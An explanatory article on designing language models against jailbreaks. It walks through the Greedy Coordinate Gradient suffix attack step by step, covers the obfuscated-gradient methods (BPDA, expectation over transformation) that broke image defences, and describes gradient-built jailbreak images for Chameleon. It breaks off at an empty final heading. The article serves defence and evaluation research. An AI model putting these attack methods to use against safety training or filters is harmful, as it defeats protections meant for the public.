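# Jailbreak resistance by design: non-differentiable components, hard output constraints and their limits

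## How attackers search for jailbreaks, and two ways a design can resist

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, like those for help with fraud or instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Since 2023, attackers have had automatic methods that search possible inputs for jailbreaks, and refusal training alone has not stopped them. Some defences therefore change how the system is built. Some of these designs make the search harder, and others restrict what the system can output, whatever the input. How well either approach can succeed depends on how the search works, which in turn depends on how a language model produces text.

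### From tokens to refusals

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a sequence, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A sampling routine then picks the next token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or, at a setting called temperature zero, by taking the most likely one. The routine appends that token, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Since the softmax never yields an exact zero, every possible reply has a nonzero probability.

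Refusal training changes these probabilities. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback steers it towards outputs that human annotators prefer. After such training, the model is far more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with an apology than with a recipe, but the recipe is still possible.

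A chatbot also wraps each message in a template. The developer's instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's text, and a marker that opens the model's turn comes after it. The user controls only the text in between. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's job harder, because the adversarial text never comes directly before the reply.

### Attackers and their access

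The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where text from a third party, such as a web page or email the model reads for the user, makes the model act against the user's wishes. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people keep calling jailbreaks prompt injections. The distinction affects what a defence must prevent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually concern content that harms the public, whereas injections target particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files. It is much easier to write a rule against unauthorised deletions than one against dangerous text.

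A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read replies. Researchers don't fully agree on where the line between them falls. Nasr and colleagues include some attackers who also see the output scores in the black-box category, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, class attacks that use logits as white-box. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks, and explains that assuming such a well-informed attacker tests a system against the worst case.

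### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known automatic attack. GCG needs white-box access because it uses gradients.

Suppose an attacker wants to lower a number, called the loss, that depends on thousands of inputs. Changing each input a little and measuring the effect would take one run per input. The gradient gives all these effects at once, as a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each input grows. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes the whole list. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Because pixels are numbers, attackers of image classifiers can use the gradient directly,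 shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and then repeating the process.

This is not possible with text, because no token lies halfway between two others. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidate token changes. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, that starts as a row of exclamation marks. The procedure then runs as follows.

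1. The attacker fixes a target prefix, an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun to comply tends to go on complying. The restatement matters because a suffix that merely changed the subject, by asking for a joke, say, could also produce a "Sure".
2. A forward pass gives the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target. With q for the request, s for the suffix and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of the target, L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | q, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).
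3. A backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the one-hot form of each suffix token. In this form a token is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. The gradient thus has an entry for every token that could stand at every position, and each entry estimates how the loss would respond to that swap.
4. For each position GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising entries. From this pool it draws 512 swaps at random, and makes 512 copies of the suffix that differ from the current one in a single token.
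5. A forward pass on each copy gives its true loss. GCG keeps the copy with the lowest loss, which is the greedy part, and returns to step 3.

Step 5 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one, so the estimates are often wrong. They are still good enough to narrow down which swaps to test. Llama, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the attack by Zou, Wang and colleagues. A 20-token suffix therefore allows about 640,000 single swaps at each step. The gradient cuts these to 5,120, and the forward passes test 512 of them.

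The loop usually runs for 500 steps of 512 forward passes each, or 256,000 forward passes for one harmful request. The 500 backward passes add the equivalent of about 1,000 more, less than half of one per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a forward pass as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, this is 1.4 trillion operations, so the full attack takes roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁷. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that the attack takes 1.8 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and uses 72 gigabytes of memory. This is more computation than most other jailbreak methods need, but still feasible.

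### What the search achieves

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output. Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests. When they optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 99 with Vicuna-7B, a lightly safeguarded open model, and on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has stronger safeguards. They also optimised a single suffix over 25 requests together. On 100 requests not used in the search, it succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2.

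The suffixes also worked on models whose weights the researchers could not access. The researchers optimised the suffixes on open models, then tried several with each request. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 86.6% of 388 requests, GPT-4 to 46.9% and Claude 2 to 2.1%. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives only partial protection against a white-box method, because an attacker can optimise the suffixes on a different model.

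Reported success rates for GCG are hard to compare. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects rates on Llama-2-7B and AdvBench that range from 23.7% to 88%. Some of the spread arises because the rates measure different things. The 88% is for a shared suffix on the 25 requests it was optimised for, where separate suffixes reached only 56%. The rate also depends heavily on how success is judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a 93.3% success rate on a small Qwen model when they checked for stock refusal phrases, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the responses.

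The search budget also affects the success rate. Tan and colleagues report a GCG success rate of only 4.0% on the much larger GPT-OSS-20B and attribute this to the more complicated loss of a large model. But they ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 forward passes, about a thirteenth of the usual number. The short search could explain their result as well as a robust model could. A low GCG success rate against a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, unless the same attack, judge and budget do well against the undefended model.

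GCG is no longer the strongest method of its kind. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, made several GCG variants faster and more successful by exploring many short search paths before committing to any. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than thirty methods derived from GCG and describes AI coding agents that wrote algorithms better than all of them, mostly by recombining parts of those methods.

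### Making the search harder

One defence is to insert a non-differentiable component, a step such as rounding or table lookup that has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. If a system rounds a value to the nearest whole number, a tiny change in the value usually doesn't change the result, so the slope is zero and the backward pass carries no information past that point. This is called gradient masking. The gradients no longer help an attacker, but inputs that break the defence still exist. Researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking results from how the defence was built. The term dates from a series of failed defences for image classifiers.

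Harmful inputs survive because the system still maps each input to a reply, or to a distribution over replies, and whether some input leads to a forbidden reply doesn't depend on the slopes an attacker can measure. Carlini and colleagues showed how many such inputs an attack can miss in an experiment that predates GCG. They first used brute force to find inputs that made the small model GPT-2 emit a particular rare token, so that each test case had a known solution. Then they ran two of the best optimisation attacks of the day on the same cases. One solved 11.1% of them and the other 3.1%, so anyone judging the model by those attacks would have thought it nearly immune. The researchers conjectured that a better attack on text would also break models with refusal training, and GCG appeared the following month.

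Text is already discrete, which weakens the case for adding more discrete steps. GCG already works despite one step that gradients cannot pass through. If its gradient were pure noise, the shortlist in step 4 would be random, but step 5 would still measure the true loss of every candidate and keep the best. The search would be slower, but the loss would still guide it. The shortlist also doesn't require a real backward pass. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces that pass with an estimate computed from the model's internal state during a forward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The purpose was speed, but an attacker facing a blocked gradient could use the same idea. Other attacks never use gradients at all.

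The better argument for these designs is that they increase the computation an attack requires. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from classical security, where it means the computation an adversary needs to break a system. They argue that a high enough work factor could deter real attackers as effectively as making their attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, but they consider this level of difficulty too low, because a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is far easier to break than a good cipher.

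In practice, an obstacle that affects only GCG mainly sends attackers to a method that needs less computation. *Risk Under Pressure* measured how much computation attacks needed to succeed on half the test requests. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations, while trying ready-made prompt templates needed about 23 trillion. Compared with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, that was a 20-fold increase for GCG and a 2.8-fold increase for the templates.

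### Making the output unavailable

A design can also use a hard output constraint, a rule enforced outside the model's learned behaviour that makes some outputs impossible or blocks them. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar to exactly zero, which the softmax alone never does. An output filter is a separate check that can block a reply while the model is writing it or afterwards.

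Searching for a better suffix is pointless against a rule of the first kind. If a program can only return "approve" or "reject", no input will make it print a recipe, even if the attacker has white-box access. Such a design can also have a certificate, which is a proven bound on how the system can behave under every attack of a stated kind. This would be unusual. NIST observes that developers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work in practice, without security proofs.

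A hard output constraint blocks exactly what its author specified, and harmful content in ordinary prose is hard to specify. Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained a word from a list, and their rule flagged a reply in which the model responded to an abusive message by saying that such language was inappropriate. A word list can also miss harmful content, since dangerous instructions may contain no rude or alarming words.

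Judging replies by meaning works better, though not perfectly. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* compares six automatic judges on 100 pairs of prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. The experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88% of the time, a rule-based check wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless cases, and one small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. The researchers wanted a way to score attacks, but an output filter has to make the same kind of judgement about every reply.

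A filter that judges by meaning is usually a neural network, so it has gradients too. In *Claudini*, the agents' algorithms attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model OpenAI built to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The best algorithm got the model to label as safe 80% of a set of dangerous requests that had not been used to develop the algorithm.

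## Why blocking gradients failed in image classifiers

The main objection to non-differentiable defences comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers had been fooling with gradients for about a decade before GCG. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to attackers. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

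An attack on a classifier starts from an ordinary image and searches for an adversarial example, a version that looks the same to a person but is misclassified. The changes must stay within a budget, commonly at most 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an image file. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the pixels to raise the loss on the correct label and pulls back any that have gone over budget. The usual score is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, so a low figure means the defence has failed.

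All nine defences were claimed, without proof, to have white-box security. Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole system except the random numbers it will draw, and they used only the kind of attack that each defence's inventors had said it would withstand.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones. In a row of l entries, entry k is 1 if the brightness is above k/l. With ten entries, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the encoding's slope there is zero, as it is for rounding.

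Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. Xie and colleagues resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a blank frame 331 pixels across. This allows more than 12,000 combinations of size and position. Each gradient is computed for only one combination, and the next run will probably use a different one.

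Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. Fifty rounds with a slope of 0.5 give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 2 give about 10¹⁵. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, has this structure. It uses a generator, a neural network that produces realistic images from lists of random numbers. Before classifying an image, Defense-GAN searches for the closest image the generator can make and classifies that one instead. The search is a long run of gradient descent, so an attacker who wants the gradient of the whole defence has to work back through every step.

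### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The defended system is f(g(x)), where g is the added step and f is the classifier together with its loss. By the chain rule, its gradient is f′(g(x)) · g′(x). If g rounds its input, g′(x) is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too. But rounding leaves f′ intact, so the attacker only needs a usable value to replace g′(x).

A step that cleans up an image has to leave it recognisable, so g(x) is close to x, and the slope of x itself is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs g as usual in the forward pass and uses 1 in place of g′(x) in the backward pass:

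∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Suppose a system rounds a number x to the nearest 0.1 to get z, and an attacker wants to lower the loss (z − 0.8)². At x = 0.32, z is 0.3 and the loss is 0.25. The true derivative is 2(0.3 − 0.8) × 0 = 0, so ordinary gradient descent never changes x. BPDA replaces the 0 with 1, which makes the derivative 2(0.3 − 0.8) × 1 = −1.0, so the attacker increases x. If each step moves x by a tenth of the slope, the search goes as follows.

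| Steps taken | x | z (x rounded) | Loss | Approximate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The same method works for any layer that a smooth function can approximate. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump in entry k with a ramp that begins at the same brightness, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1). The slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors matter less as the steps add up.

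The attacker keeps the real layer in the forward pass to measure the real system's loss. In the example, dropping the rounding would give a loss of 0.0036 at x = 0.74, but the real system rounds 0.74 down to 0.7 and has a loss of 0.01. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed against another defence, PixelDefend. GCG similarly uses the backward pass to suggest changes and the forward pass to measure their real loss. It never has to differentiate the tokenizer because it searches over tokens directly.

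### Averaging and reparameterisation

The reply to randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker can't know which t it will draw, but can optimise the average result over all of them. An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

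where t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. Against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many resizing patterns as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of patterns, had left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Defences that randomly alter a prompt invite the same kind of averaging.

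Reparameterisation lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a long loop inside the defence g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Writing the image as x = h(z) then gives f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. The right-hand side doesn't contain the loop, so the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients.

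For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of h is the generator G, since an image that G can make is already its own closest match. The attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where the first term keeps the new image close to the original x, ℓ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and c sets the balance between them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this always found an adversarial example, in under a minute per image. The changes were about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required.

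But those images failed against Defense-GAN as its inventors had built it, because its imperfect search for the closest match changed them enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then resorted to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images, so they broke the defence only partially. The flaw in the search protected Defense-GAN better than its underlying idea did, so the result gives little reason for confidence in that idea.

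### What remained of the nine defences

The table gives the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured under their attacks. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger and harder set. The budget is the largest change to any pixel. Where it is marked "average", it is the root-mean-square change over all pixels.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
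|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
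| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The input transformations, by Guo and colleagues, included JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in the inventors' own tests. PixelDefend, which moves an image towards a more probable one before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46%. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence. It depends on a nearest-neighbour search that is hard to differentiate, but Athalye and colleagues needed no new technique to evade it. They ignored the detector, made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and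 found that the detector passed 97% of them as normal.

Adversarial training is the contrast. It trains the classifier on attacked images until it learns to label them correctly. With θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ε for the budget, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to minimize its loss on inputs that an attacker has chosen to maximize that loss. Attackers can still use the model's gradients, but following them leads to a wrong label less often. The researchers could not push the defense's accuracy below what its inventors had claimed, although 47% accuracy under attack is still far from safe.

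Masking gradients can also make adversarial training less effective. Buckman and colleagues combined it with thermometer encoding and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the network was never trained to withstand a strong one.

### Warning signs

An evaluation can go wrong in this way without anyone noticing, because an attack that fails for lack of a gradient produces the same high score as a robust classifier. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking, each of which would be very odd if the attack were working properly:

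- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
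- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These checks are easy to run, and researchers still catch defences with them. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* reports that tests published in 2024 exposed gradient masking in two rival defences, because black-box attacks were more effective against both than a standard white-box suite. The list of checks isn't exhaustive, though, and a defence can pass some of them and still mask its gradients.

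Masking can also occur without a discrete component or any intention to mislead, so checking a design for non-differentiable parts is not enough to rule it out. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for scanned ballots that became so confident that their output was exactly 0 or 1 in the computer's limited precision, which made the gradient zero until a different loss function restored it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a fully differentiable front end that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard projected gradient descent, although other attacks could break it completely.

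### Image defences tested from 2024 to 2026

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis found ineffective. Some of the most recent failures closely repeat the mistakes of 2018.

SABRE, which cleans up an image before classification, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found several warning signs in the published results, including an accuracy of about 93% under attacks with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey. The inventors had tested SABRE with BPDA although SABRE already had a good gradient, so BPDA's approximation weakened their attack. Without BPDA, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

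They then added a rounding step with a hand-written gradient that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini applied BPDA to that step, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. A third version rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini removed the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, put it back for the final test, and again measured 0% accuracy. The fourth version had no rounding, and reversing the direction of each attack step cut its accuracy to 4%.

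"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more serious proposal, adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, predicts the label from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with an operation called CrossMax that discounts extreme ones. Its gradients produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which many researchers took as a sign of real robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked the attack that the inventors had used. They altered the classifier so that every test image had an adversarial example within the attack's permitted range, and the attack still failed to find one for 40% of the images.

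Their own attack shows how much each kind of masking had contributed. On CIFAR-10, the standard test suite left 62% accuracy, and a longer run of projected gradient descent left 54%. Creating the altered images on a copy that took a plain average of the votes, then using them against the real system, reduced accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the randomness gave 28%, and more steps with a different loss gave 11%. One of the defence's inventors found a bug in an early version of this evaluation that let the changes be ten times larger than allowed. The figures here are corrected and come from 100 test images.

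Image compression has a more mixed record as a defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several compression methods on ImageNet against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images, kept 79% accuracy when the attack used its own gradient. An attack that ignored the compression reduced accuracy to 27%, so the weaker attacker did better. BPDA with a slope of 1 reduced it to 3%, and BPDA with a second network that imitated Hyperprior reduced it to 0.02%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made almost no difference to the original attack, so the gradient contained almost no information. Accuracy with JPEG compression fell to 0.24%.

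Methods that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree, resisted attacks better. One of them, CRDR, kept 21% accuracy under the best attack in the main comparison. Räber and colleagues found no sign that the realism increased gradient masking, and they attribute the resistance to reconstructions that stay close to natural images. But the 21% figure overstates that resistance, because the main comparison used only ten attack steps. In a separate test on fewer images, some resistance remained after 400 steps, but accuracy was only about 6%.

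Results for another family of defences, diffusion purifiers, depend heavily on how well the attacker approximates the gradient. These defences add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The original design, DiffPure, needs dozens of steps, and storing what is needed to differentiate through all of them takes a lot of memory. Its inventors reported 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and later researchers reduced this to 51%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 46% for the same defence after computing the full gradient and averaging over many random draws.

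BPDA with a slope of 1 poorly approximates these purifiers because they redraw much of the image even when nobody has attacked it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still uses it to test a purifier called SSNI. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this attack with one that uses a fast three-step purifier as a stand-in. With a budget of 4/255, the attack using a slope of 1 succeeded against SSNI 64% of the time, compared with 91% for the one using the stand-in.

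Wang and colleagues attacked eight purifiers without using their gradients. They made adversarial images with the stand-in purifier and the same classifier that the defences protected, then sent those images through the eight other purifiers. Success rates ranged from 58% to 96%. Against JPEG, which has no useful gradient, the rate was 82%, compared with 19% for an attack that took no account of purification. This is a problem for anyone who relies on keeping a purifier's details secret.

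The choice of stand-in gradient matters just as much in networks that are discrete throughout. Spiking neural networks pass information in all-or-nothing pulses, so both training and gradient-based attacks need a stand-in. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tries several in its attacks, because reusing the one from training may give a misleadingly weak result. An attack's failure with one stand-in is therefore poor evidence that no good one exists.

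### What the result leaves open

Athalye and colleagues broke particular defences, which does not prove that every discrete component is useless. Their method works only if the attacker can find a smooth function close enough to the real one, and some designs might prevent that. Rounding is easy to approximate because its output rises with its input. A step that scrambled its input might be harder to approximate, but the classifier would still have to classify images correctly from the scrambled output.

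A discrete step can also help for reasons unrelated to gradients. Carlini cites a 2017 result in which rounding every MNIST pixel to pure black or pure white alone limited attack success to 13%. Most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 seldom moves one past the midpoint, and the rounding removes it. When Carlini changed SABRE's rounding on the same images to increments of 0.1, the attack succeeded every time. Both versions have a slope of zero almost everywhere, but only the coarser rounding removed the attacker's changes.

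A defence might still work if adversarial examples exist but are too hard to find. Athalye and colleagues dismissed small obstacles, writing that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. But Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that fooling a classifier can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic scheme.

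Their construction starts with a classifier that has adversarial examples and attaches a short digital signature to each genuine input. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if the signature doesn't match. An attacker can still find a small change that would fool the old classifier, but then needs a valid signature for the changed input. Adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no attacker with realistic computing power can find them.

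Garg and colleagues built this task for the proof, and left open whether anything similar is possible for ordinary images. The method would be even harder to use against jailbreaks, because the signature protects an honest input from later tampering, and in a jailbreak the attacker writes the original message.

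## Discrete tokenizers and other discrete steps inside the model

Some language models contain discrete steps that their developers added to handle pictures and sound in the same way as text, or to save computation and memory, rather than for security. Several of these steps block gradients as completely as the rounding layers in the failed image defences. Attacks on these models therefore test whether such steps make jailbreaks harder to find.

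### How an image becomes tokens

Some language models take in images through an adapter. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the adapter, a small network, converts these into embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model. Every step is differentiable, so a backward pass can compute how changing each pixel would affect the probability of an affirmative reply. Carlini and colleagues used this method to jailbreak such models in 2023.

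Early-fusion models such as Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, turn images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learn from images and text together from the start.

1. An encoder turns the image into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each.
2. A quantizer compares each vector h with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors e₁, e₂, … learned in training, and picks the nearest entry: q = argminₖ ‖h − eₖ‖.
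3. The language model receives only the number q, and looks up the embedding for that token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in its own table.

The lookup in step 2 divides the space of possible vectors into cells, and every vector in a cell gets the same token. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues describe the lookup as piecewise constant in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026). Like rounding, it has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

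BPDA's usual slope of 1 works for plain rounding but not for step 3, which turns 256 numbers into 4,096 unrelated numbers. An attacker therefore needs a different stand-in.

### The tokenizer shortcut

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained a stand-in for Chameleon, which was then the only open early-fusion model. They call it a tokenizer shortcut. It is a two-layer network that takes each of the encoder's 1,024 vectors and skips the codebook. They built two versions:

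- The embedding shortcut maps a vector directly to the 4,096 numbers of a language-model embedding.
- The one-hot shortcut maps it to a probability for each of 16,384 tokens. The model then receives the average of those tokens' embeddings, weighted by probability.

Chameleon's training data is proprietary, so the researchers trained both shortcuts on part of MIMIC-IT, an open dataset of images with instructions. They trained the embedding shortcut to match the direction of the embedding from the real tokenizer, measured by cosine similarity. They trained the one-hot shortcut to predict which token the real tokenizer would output, using cross-entropy loss.

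With a shortcut in place, the attacker can optimise an image by ordinary gradient descent. For a single request, the loss is

L(image) = p(refusal opening | image, request) − p(affirmative opening | image, request),

and each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers it: image ← image − α · sign(∂L/∂image). The search ran for 500 steps from an ordinary photograph, with no limit on how distorted the picture could become. As with GCG, the affirmative opening had to restate the request. A bare "Sure" succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests with either shortcut. The refusal term turned out to be no help, and the best attacks left it out.

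### What happened when the real tokenizer came back

Rando and colleagues optimised one image for each of 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without an attack, the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon gave unsafe replies to 2.5% of the requests. The table shows the attack success rate when the shortcut stayed in the model and when the same kind of image passed through the real tokenizer.

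| Shortcut | Shortcut active | Real tokenizer restored |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0% | 0% |
| One-hot | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Only the right-hand column describes an attack on Chameleon as a company would deploy it, because a user can upload a picture but can't replace part of the model. Someone who runs their own copy can keep the shortcut active, but can also disable refusals more directly by subtracting a "refusal direction" from the model's internal state, which gave 81.3% in the same study.

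The fall to zero shows that the codebook removed something the attack relied on. The embedding shortcut can produce vectors that correspond to no token, and the search probably came to depend on them. The real tokenizer replaces each such vector with the nearest codebook vector, so no image can get them into the model. The one-hot shortcut produces mixtures of real tokens, so less is lost when the tokenizer picks one of them.

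But the remaining protection was measured against images from a search that used the shortcut in place of the real tokenizer in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found this approach much weaker than keeping the real layer in the forward pass, so 47.5% is better read as a minimum than as a measure of the tokenizer's true resistance.

The one-hot attack also depended heavily on the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly the shortcut spreads its probabilities. At temperature 1, the shortcut put nearly all the probability on one token, so the gradients for all others vanished and no image worked with the real tokenizer. The success rate was 36.0% at 4, 47.5% at the chosen value of 6, and zero again at 10. An evaluator who had tried only 1 or 10 might have concluded that Chameleon's tokenizer was a successful defence.

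GCG, a text-only attack, succeeded on 63.8% of the requests in 200 steps. Against the real image tokenizer, Rando and colleagues' best image attack did worse than GCG. Their conclusion that image attacks outperform text attacks holds only when the shortcut is active.

Finding the images took less computation, though. Both methods needed about 100 steps to succeed. An image step takes one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens, while a GCG step runs 512 forward passes over a 20-token suffix. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, the researchers estimated a total of about 400,000 token operations for an image and 1.06 million for GCG.

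A single image optimised on ten requests also worked on other requests. With the embedding shortcut, it reached a 72.5% success rate, the figure in the paper's abstract, but images made with this shortcut had failed completely when the real tokenizer was restored. None of the shared images transferred to other models. They never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model, they reached 10.0%, compared with 8.8% with no attack. GCG suffixes reached up to 41.3% on LLaVA, so an attacker without access to the weights would have done better with text.

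### Relaxing text tokens and making them sparse again

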